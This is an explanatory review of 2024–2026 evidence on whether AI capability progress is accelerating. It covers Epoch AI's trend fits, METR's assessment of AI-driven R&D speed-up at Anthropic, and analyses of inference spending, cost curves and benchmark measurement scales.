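Epoch AI's study of April 2026 compares curves in this way. It uses four metrics: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a combined mathematics index, and an index made from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI built the last two with a method from educational testing, in which the chance that model i answers question j correctly is

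σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

where σ is the logistic function, θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. This puts results from several mathematics benchmarks on one scale even when different models took different tests. For WeirdML, Epoch AI first adjusted the scores for lucky guesses and for questions on which a perfect score is impossible.

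It then fitted eight curves to each metric.

| Curve | Form | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning models and all others | constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | one line, or a line with one bend if BIC prefers it | constant, or changing once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises very gradually |
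| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch AI had already taken logarithms of the time horizons, so the global line in this table means ordinary exponential growth in horizons. The exponential curve means the doubling time keeps shrinking.

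Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date and measured its errors on later results. It then added one observation to the fitting data and repeated the process. The first fits used data up to January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI checked predictions at five distances, from the next model to a year ahead, but chose in advance to rank the curves by their errors over six months. An analyst who chose after seeing the results could pick a distance that put a favourite curve first.

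Separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions overall on ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models had. The broad result held for all four data preparation methods described earlier. Unlike METR's table of doubling times, ECI and the mathematics index don't use human working time, so the flat stretch in difficulty that Fithian found cannot explain a bend in them.

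WeirdML showed no speed-up, and the global line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. If so, the speed-up would be real but wouldn't extend to all AI progress. The other three metrics draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so companies can easily use reinforcement learning. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a speed-up, and this one exception is weak evidence against the other three metrics.

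The three metrics that agree are not fully independent, since they cover many of the same models and ECI includes some of the same mathematics benchmarks. Testing on later data guards against slopes fitted to random errors, but it can't remove every advantage of hindsight. Epoch AI drew up its list of curves in 2026, when the effect of reasoning models was already well known, whereas a forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to include a reasoning split. The test periods also overlap and cover only about two years, so there are far fewer independent trials than fits.

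Epoch AI also found that several of the steadily steepening curves did well on each metric, and it does not claim to know the exact growth rate. The study is good evidence against a single constant slope since 2023 for these three metrics, but much weaker evidence that the slope changed once and then stayed constant.

### Four curves with one past and several futures

The Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data mentioned earlier had the same difficulty distinguishing between trends. It estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, and tried four shapes for the trend in ability: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. For models up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, all four had an average squared error of 0.067 when predicting whether a model would succeed at a task.

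In the forecasts, the curve that levels off almost never reaches a 50% horizon of one month, while the other three eventually reach any horizon. Some forecasters use an 80% horizon of 125 years as a mark of fully automated coding. Weighting the quadratic and the power law equally gives an average date of April 2031 for that horizon, and the straight line gives a date about 1.7 years later.

One of METR's researchers replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the curves would fit the earlier models badly. The researcher guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole record best. When the reanalysis was rerun with the older models included, the gap between the best and worst curves shrank from about 6 points of predictive score to about 3, so the early data did not help rule out curves by that score. They did reveal a kink before Claude 3.5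 Sonnet, released in June 2024, which a single smooth curve fits poorly. The rerun did not test a line with a bend, the explanation that Epoch AI found most accurate.

The scoring method probably explains part of the tie. It hides one result at a time and predicts it from all the others, and a model's performance on its other tasks already shows how able it is, whichever growth curve the analyst prefers. Epoch AI's method hides all results after a certain date, so it tests a growth curve better, but it has far fewer data points.

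### A second break, at Anthropic

In 2026 the debate shifted to whether progress had sped up again. Much of it concerns AECI, a version of Epoch AI's index that Anthropic adapted for its own use. AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

Anthropic published AECI as a chart, and AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reads the values off it. The analysis identifies a mistake in the first version: Anthropic had given the fixed score of 130 to the wrong release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic corrected this in its next system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. An error that only shifts or stretches the scale multiplies any two slopes by the same factor, so it would not change their ratio. The ratio of slopes is therefore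 a sensible way to look for a speed-up on a scale with arbitrary units.

The ratio still depends on where the analyst places the breakpoint. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, Anthropic reported it for different breakpoints. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, a ratio of 1.86, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6, a ratio of 4.28. The steeper line covers only about two months, and Anthropic cautioned that it did not know whether the faster slope would continue. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the older trend.

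The apparent speed-up also depended on the comparison group. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's AECI, but was roughly on trend on an outside estimate of its public ECI score. Todd suspected that the two indexes weight coding and mathematics differently. A reader pointed out that the outside estimate was converted from Anthropic's AECI scores. The conversion mainly allowed Mythos Preview to be compared with OpenAI and Google models instead of only with earlier Claude models. Todd thought the most likely explanations were that Anthropic was catching up, that one data point was a fluke, or that an unusually large training run had brought later progress forward.

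By autumn there were more data. At Anthropic's invitation, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal records and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures:

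| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The interval in the second row describes the uncertainty within one analysis. The third row adds the effect of the analyst's choices, and its lowest value is close to no speed-up. METR suggests two reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

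### What readers could not check

METR also used evidence other than AECI, but Anthropic, which had the right to redact private information, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Even so, readers can assess the AECI chart themselves but have to take the redacted evidence on trust.

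In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that document. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the company's fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who had no part in METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Whether it has depends partly on the baseline. METR compared the past year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and it lists an unusually slow earlier period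 among the reasons the true acceleration might be smaller. The policy uses the fastest sustained pace as its baseline, which could only make the ratio the same or lower.

Small differences in the ratio have large consequences for what AI must be doing inside the company. In Cotra's simple model, researchers improve algorithms while training compute keeps growing at its old rate. If progress as a whole is r times as fast, and algorithms used to supply a share s of it, then algorithmic progress must be

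m = 1 + (r − 1) / s

times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, which AI does not supply, so the model requires their labour to be m² times as productive. Cotra puts m at about 2.5 to 3 when r is 2, which corresponds to s between two-thirds and one-half. On the same assumptions, a ratio of 1.9 means that AI has made researchers 5.5 to 7.8 times as productive, and a ratio of 1.4 means 2.6 to 3.2 times. Whether to include other developers' models therefore changes the implied effect on researchers more than twofold.

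### The same chart, redrawn

METR's published AECI chart has a separate trend line for each period, which encourages readers to see two slopes. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) worried that these lines framed the data too strongly and used Claude to redraw the chart in several ways, starting with a version without trend lines.

Removing the unreleased models changes the conclusion most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone could argue from the public models alone for a single step up at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule that out, and notes that adding recent ones raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. The evidence for a lasting change of slope therefore depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot test. Two of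 these models share dates with public models, and their scores differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same underlying models, in which case they add less information than two new models would.

Progress looks faster still on a chart without the Mythos family. Using Opus models, plus two Sonnet models without Opus counterparts, dprkay found a recent slope of 34.8 points a year, against 27 to 29 for the larger Mythos models. The two slopes can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay partly attributes the faster slope to Anthropic now being able to train Opus models on Mythos output, which would let Opus catch up quickly for a while.

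When dprkay allowed for both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research raised this to 1.69. So a jump explains some of METR's 1.9, but a substantial speed-up remains. dprkay thinks progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached about twice the old rate, though the error bars are so large that the whole pattern could still be noise.

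### One speed-up for each developer

The frontier's slope is the leading company's slope, so a company that speeds up while behind does not affect the frontier until it takes the lead.

In a post responding to METR's assessment, nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace of improvement once, at different times. The post appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread begun that year. On the public ECI, the frontier's slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024. Looking at companies separately, nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's models sped up then and Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's slope roughly doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible without AECI or any unreleased models. The frontier as a whole is not improving four times as fast as before 2024, as it would be if its pace had doubled twice.

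In an invented example, OpenAI improves by 8 points a year until 2024 and by 16 afterwards, while Anthropic improves by 9 until late 2025 and by 18 afterwards. A chart of Anthropic's models shows the rate of progress doubling in late 2025. A chart of the frontier shows the rate rising from 16 points a year to 18 when Anthropic takes the lead, an increase of 12.5%. Both charts are correct, and a headline about "AI progress" could be based on either.

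This may help explain why METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers. This explanation doesn't predict 1.4 exactly, partly because METR's baseline starts in March 2024 and so includes several months before OpenAI's speed-up. Those slower months make the later pace look faster.

The larger disagreement is about the cause. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may have the same cause as OpenAI's earlier one, large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because the agents were not yet good enough. Some of Anthropic's statements fit this account. Its system card for Mythos Preview attributes the gains Anthropic could identify to human research, without significant help from AI. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its trend changed, so the explanation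 works only if the scale of the training matters more than when the method arrived.

METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But it tentatively estimates that AI assistance now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its reasons for the 80% estimate are redacted, so outsiders can't weigh them against nostalgebraist's explanation.

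Future models could help distinguish between the two explanations. If Anthropic has had a late version of OpenAI's speed-up, the frontier should settle at a pace not much faster than OpenAI's after 2024. If AI is increasingly speeding up the research that produces it, both the frontier trend and OpenAI's own trend should steepen again.

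## The case that higher scores are partly bought with higher spending

Reasoning models arrived as the trend sped up in 2024, and they write far more text per answer than earlier models did. Longer answers take more inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference every time someone asks a question. A rising score can therefore reflect more capable models, more spending per attempt, or both. If extra spending explains most of the rise, the trend will weaken once an answer costs more than it is worth.

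### How much of a gain comes from longer answers

*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (October 2025), compared the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord assumed was its starting point. Ord plotted scores against answer length on a log axis. The reasoning model's scores lay along a straight line, and the older model's score was a little below it. That gap is how much training raised the score at the same answer length. The rest of the improvement came from longer answers, up to 30 times the length.

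| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Further gain with longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice mathematics contest) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Two Epoch AI researchers had earlier estimated the share at about half, using the same pair of models. They attributed all the improvement that remained with the reasoning model's thinking switched off to training. They noted that this split was uncertain because the model's answers were still about twice as long as the older model's. Ord included that extra length in his calculation.

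Ord's split attributes to spending alone the points that needed both spending and training. Reinforcement learning taught the newer model to make good use of a much longer answer, and the comparison doesn't show that the older model would have gained 28 points if allowed answers of the same length. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget. It estimates that a developer who cuts training compute tenfold needs about 25 times as much inference compute to make up for it.

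Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, looked for the effect across many models. They multiplied the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer, and then fitted

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × t + c × ln(price)

where p is the score as a fraction and t is the date in years. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which, unlike a percentage, has no maximum. Without the last term, b shows how fast scores rose. With it, b shows how fast they rose among models that cost the same to run. The results for GPQA Diamond depend on which models go into the fit.

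| Models in the fit | Data points | Yearly rise in log-odds | Yearly rise at a fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that no earlier model beat on both score and price | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| All models | 138 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Record-setters only | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A rise of 1.30 takes a score from 50% to 79% in a year, and a rise of 0.68 takes it from 50% to 66%. The claim that about half of the progress on this benchmark was associated with higher prices rests on the first row. That row's selection rule strengthens the association, because a model that costs more than an earlier one enters the sample only if it also scores higher. The association also appears in the second row, which has no such rule. It disappears among the seven record-setters, but date alone accounts for 97% of the variation in their scores, which leaves almost nothing for price to explain.

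On the mock AIME, holding price fixed lowered the rate of progress by only 15%, although the share of gains that Ord attributed to longer answers was highest there. Both results can be right, because Ord counted tokens over a single step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, while Gundlach and colleagues counted dollars from April 2024 to November 2025, when the price of a token was generally falling. An answer can grow much longer without costing much more, so adjusting for tokens and adjusting for dollars can give different results for the same models.

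### Is AI work getting more expensive relative to human work?

Those benchmarks ask the same questions of every model. Time horizons raise a different problem, because better models attempt longer tasks, and longer tasks cost more for anyone. In December 2025 Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, proposed an "hourly" cost to deal with this:

hourly cost = (cost of attempting a task at the model's 50% horizon) / (length of that horizon)

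The hours are human working time, as in the horizon itself. If run costs and horizons both grow exponentially, then

1 / T(hourly cost) = 1 / T(run cost) − 1 / T(horizon)

where T is a doubling time. For example, if horizons double every 7 months and run costs every 5, the hourly cost doubles every 17.5 months. If both double every 7 months, it stays the same.

METR's total spending on each model was unsuitable for this calculation because METR runs models until their performance levels off, and sometimes far beyond that point. Ord instead read values from a METR chart of time horizon against cost. On each model's curve, Ord marked the "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and the "saturation point", where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

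The lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for xAI's Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. The models cost far more near the top of their ranges, where Grok 4 reached $13 an hour and o3 reached $350, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending partly drives METR's trend. But METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of an older model, o1, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower.

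*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a February 2026 reply from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that higher spending matters only if it rises as a share of what a person would cost. If a model takes on tasks twice as long at twice the cost, that share stays the same, and its developer can repeat the improvement without running into a limit. If better results require a larger share of the human cost, the gains will run out as that share approaches 100%. The post illustrates this with invented curves. It says that most progress in 2025 was probably of the repeatable kind, with exceptions such as the AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

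Redwood Research followed this with an analysis of METR's data. For each model, Redwood divided the inference cost of successful runs on tasks near the model's 50% horizon by the cost of having a human do the same tasks. The ratio was typically about 3% for current frontier models and had not risen as horizons grew. Redwood then counted a run as a success only if it cost less than a set fraction of the human cost. With caps of a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second, horizons since 2024 doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, about as fast as with no cap.

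The analysis also explains why Ord's figures are so high. METR's chart uses the same maximum budget for every task, and a model's 50% horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks longer than the horizon. The budget therefore has to cover those longer tasks, but Ord divided it by the shorter horizon. GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks cost a median of $1.29, whereas Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

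Redwood's method has its own bias, since models may succeed mostly on cheap tasks. Including failed runs raised the ratio for OpenAI's early reasoning models but didn't produce an upward trend. The costs are also estimates, because METR's data usually include only the total tokens for each run. Even so, Redwood's analysis is better evidence than Ord's on whether AI is losing its price advantage over people, because it uses the cost of individual tasks and covers more models.

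It does not show that progress would have been as fast on a fixed dollar budget. At $120 an hour, 1/32 of the human cost is 31 cents for a five-minute task and almost $19 for a five-hour task, so the allowed spending grows with the horizon. Ord is right that the cost of each run has risen, but Redwood's data suggest that the value of the work has risen about as fast.

### Five ways to take spending into account

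Ord and Redwood each divided by something different, and there are more options. In July 2026 METR surveyed them, starting from a curve s(x) that gives the score a model reaches after spending x. Take two invented models and let s be the percentage of tasks they solve:

Model A: s(x) = 50x / (x + 1)

Model B: s(x) = 80x / (x + 30)

Model A's score rises quickly with spending, but it can never solve more than 50% of the tasks. Model B takes more spending before its score starts to rise, and it can solve at most 80%.

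| Spending per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 25% | 3% |
| $10 | 45% | 20% |
| $100 | 50% | 62% |
| $1,000 | 50% | 78% |

The curves cross at about $47, where both models solve 49%. A is better below that budget and B is better above it. The ranking of real models sometimes depends on budget too. In a METR chart that Ord discusses, o1 does better than its successors o3 and GPT-5 when all three have a small token budget.

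Most benchmarks report score at fixed spending, which is the height of the curve at one chosen budget. Users with that budget can compare these scores to find the model that will do best for them. In the example, an evaluator who picks $10 will recommend A, and one who picks $100 will recommend B.

A second measure is the score where the curve flattens. If "flat" means that doubling the budget adds less than one percentage point, A flattens at about $23 with a score of 48%, and B at about $1,150 with 78%. METR aims for this point when it measures time horizons. This is the right measure for judging what a well-funded group could do with a model. Jailbreak tests involve a similar choice about how much effort to allow the attacker. Some curves never flatten within any budget an evaluator can afford, so they have no such score to report.

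Spending at fixed score is the smallest budget that reaches a target score. A score of 40% costs $4 with A and $30 with B. A score of 60% costs $90 with B, and A cannot reach it at any price. This measure shows how quickly an existing ability is becoming cheaper, but it does not capture abilities that earlier models lacked.

Cost per success is the price of an attempt divided by its chance of succeeding. At $10 per attempt, each solved task costs $22 with A and $50 with B. At $100 per attempt, it costs $202 with A and $163 with B. A business that can easily recognise a correct result would want this number. It also equals the expected cost of retrying one task until it succeeds, but only if every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Real attempts often don't meet this condition, since a model may fail the same task every time, as GPT-5 did on some of METR's tasks.

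The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which a model does at least as well as a person with the same money. Suppose people gain one percentage point for every $5, so their curve is s(x) = x / 5. Model A matches them where 50 / (x + 1) = 1/5, which gives a horizon of $249, and the same calculation for B gives $370. An employer could use the horizon to decide when a project is large enough to need a person. A model that beats people at every budget has no finite expenditure horizon.

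### Seven benchmarks with much larger budgets

In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published measured curves of score against inference compute for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes its token budgets as 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults. The main experiment ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks, with ten runs per task. Two sets of cybersecurity tests, on partly different models, came from the Institute's earlier work.

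| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain beyond the usual budget | Still rising at the largest budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | mostly the newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | a few models |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | all six models |
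| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | mixed |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | none |
| 71 hacking challenges | not given | 50 million | not given | all ten models |
| The Last Ones (a 32-step simulated cyberattack) | not given | 100 million | not given | three of five models |

The study counted a curve as still rising if its last doubling of tokens implied a gain of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase. TerminalBench can show a small gain and still be rising because the study measured gains from the top of the usual range, and going from 7.3 to 10 million tokens is an increase of only 37%. Its gain of 1.3 points works out at about nine points per tenfold increase. The same calculation for SWE-Bench Pro gives about one point per tenfold increase, right at the threshold, which is why its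 results are mixed. HealthBench is the only benchmark on which every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

The experiment changed more than the number of tokens. Models could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and the software summarised earlier work when a run became too long for the model to read at once. In half of the runs, the model was also told whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, larger budgets raised scores by 8.3 points without that feedback and by 15.5 points with it. A user can often supply such feedback for code that has to pass a test, but cannot for an open scientific question.

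The study's scoring was also generous, counting a run as a success if any of its answers was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The FrontierMath result should also be treated with caution, since it comes from 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

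Scores depend on how a token budget is divided as well as on its size. Dividing the same number of tokens among ten separate runs, and counting a success if any run succeeded, raised the average on HealthBench from 50% to 78%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. HealthBench scores therefore looked insensitive to spending only when the extra tokens went into longer runs rather than more runs.

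### Why a small budget can hide progress

McFadyen and colleagues also found that, on all six benchmarks with enough tasks to analyse, newer models solved tasks that older ones could not. On five of the six, newer models also solved tasks within their reach more consistently, but they used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. The newly solved tasks tended to be harder, and harder tasks often take more tokens.

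With a small fixed budget, runs on those tasks are cut off and counted as failures. Older models lose little, because they would not have solved the tasks anyway. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier as the budget grew, while their successors generally kept gaining. Smaller budgets therefore hide more of the difference between generations. In the invented example, if A is last year's model and B is this year's, scores fall by 25 points on a $10 test and rise by 28 on a $1,000 test.

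Large budgets can also hide differences between models if the tasks are too easy. METR cites an analysis by the Institute that capped runs at 2.5 million tokens because models otherwise succeeded too often for their time horizons to be calculated. A budget that separates one generation of models well may be too small for the next, while a budget large enough for the newest models may require harder tasks. Comparing generations over a wide range of budgets avoids guessing in advance which budget will be informative.

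### An expenditure horizon measured on NanoGPT

METR tested the expenditure horizon in July 2026 on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The contest suits this test because progress has been fairly regular and anyone can check a new record cheaply.

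METR first estimated the cost of human progress. It interviewed two prolific contestants and used an AI model to estimate how many hours of work each record took, then raised the model's estimates to match the interviews. This gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to spend on its own running costs and the chips it used for experiments. METR reran their solutions many times, because small differences in training time are often noise. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress at first, but their gains disappeared in the reruns, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with a final speed-up of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached $3,300 with one of about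 1.5%.

For comparison, METR values all the human work on the contest at roughly $250,000. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that produced only about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's, and would have rejected some of the others because they were too closely tuned to the exact target.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the price of human progress.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
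|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold and reverses the order of the two models. Like the time horizons based on human reliability, this measure depends on where two curves cross, so it is very sensitive to their slopes. METR's estimate of the human cost could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because it leaves out most of the earlier research that contestants drew on.

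The AI and human cost figures also cover different things. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most AI runs, but METR left computing costs out of the human figure because the contestants it interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 across all their records. METR thinks a more economical set-up would lower the AI costs without dramatically changing the horizons. The test is good evidence that the newer models, unlike the older ones, could make real improvements, but a claim that expenditure horizons had doubled would need a much more reliable estimate of what human work costs.

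### Old scores get cheaper while new records get more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the best-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. These findings are consistent because the first price is for a fixed score, while the second is for the record score, which changes each year.

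Suppose last year's best score cost $100 to achieve at the time and costs $10 now, while this year's best score costs $300. The cost of the best score has tripled even though the price of last year's score has fallen tenfold, and matching the new record now costs thirty times as much as matching the old one.

How fast prices fell depends on the sample, the benchmark and the score. Among models that no earlier model beat on both score and price, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval of 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on the mock AIME (5.3 to 25.9). Including all models lowered these estimates to 3.8 and 7.0. For SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark with only 13 data points in the main sample, the interval includes no fall. The estimates varied even more with the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest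 band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Only part of the fall in price reflects better methods. Any company can run open-weight models, which leaves little room for high profit margins. The price of these models fell about threefold a year once the effect of cheaper hardware was removed. That figure is the better measure of technical progress, while the full fall in price is more useful to a customer deciding when to buy.

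In older data from Epoch AI, prices fell much faster, by factors of 9 to 900 per year across six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 40 per year, based on a fitted line. Using only the first and last prices, $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024, gives a factor of between 26 and 27 per year.

These are also prices per token, so they leave out the extra tokens that reasoning models use, and the data stop in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges that these prices are not ideal evidence for today's models and estimates that costs fall very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In its example, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but each token cost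 more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

Epoch AI offered these figures in response to Ord, who had compared models that were each at the frontier when they came out. A forecast of when AI will first be able to do a job should use frontier performance, whatever it costs, but a forecast of when companies will adopt it must also allow for the wait until the price comes down. If a new ability costs F times what buyers will pay, and its price falls by a factor of r each year, the wait is ln F / ln r years. For something ten times too expensive, that is 12 months if prices fall tenfold a year and 17 months if they fall fivefold. Epoch AI warns that the real wait could be longer, because small, cheap models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

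## The case that AI capability has no scale on which speed can be measured

The arguments so far about how fast AI capability has grown, and how much that growth cost, depend on capability being a quantity, so that this year's gain can be larger or smaller than last year's. Lewis (August 2026) challenges that assumption in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Lewis accepts that benchmarks can rank models. But calling progress "accelerating" or "slowing" requires an interval scale, on which a one-unit gain means the same increase in ability at every level. Lewis thinks nobody has such a scale for AI.

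Suppose a developer gives the same test to its best model every year and gets these invented results.

| Year | Percent correct | Odds of a correct answer | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 95% | 20.1 | 3 |

Progress slows when measured in percentages, which rise by 23, 15 and 7 points. It speeds up when measured in odds and is constant when measured in the logarithm of the odds. The same model is best in every column, because each column is an increasing function of the others, but whether progress is accelerating depends on which column is used.

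An analyst can likewise rescale any record of rising scores so that progress is steady. If the frontier's score rises over time as f(t), applying the inverse function f⁻¹ replaces each score with the date on which the frontier first reached it, and progress on that scale is always one unit a year. A record of scores therefore can't establish a speed-up unless the analyst has a reason to prefer one scale to another. A nonlinear change of scale like this one can alter the ratio of two slopes, whereas a change of units, which only shifts or stretches the scale, can't.

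Lewis divides the problem into two steps, from the score to the skill being tested and from that skill to whatever people care about. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better. A ranking can be correct even if the connection at each step is loose, but a claim about the size of a gap requires both connections to be almost exact.

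*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Vaintrob, 2026) had made a similar argument in February, with an example where even the ranking of two models is doubtful. On FrontierMath, one Gemini model seemed to solve about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest ones, while another solved about 60% and 5%. Which model is better at mathematics depends on how much weight the hardest problems get.

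### What each measure leaves open

Percent correct has a floor and a ceiling, but Lewis's main objection is that equal gains between them can differ in value. For an autopilot, almost all the value may lie in going from 99% to 99.99%, while for a system that looks for scientific breakthroughs, the first 1% may matter most. Vaintrob adds that a benchmark's designers decide how many problems of each kind to include. A 20-point jump on a set of 300 problems means 60 more solved, which could reflect a broad improvement or one new skill that solves 60 similar problems.

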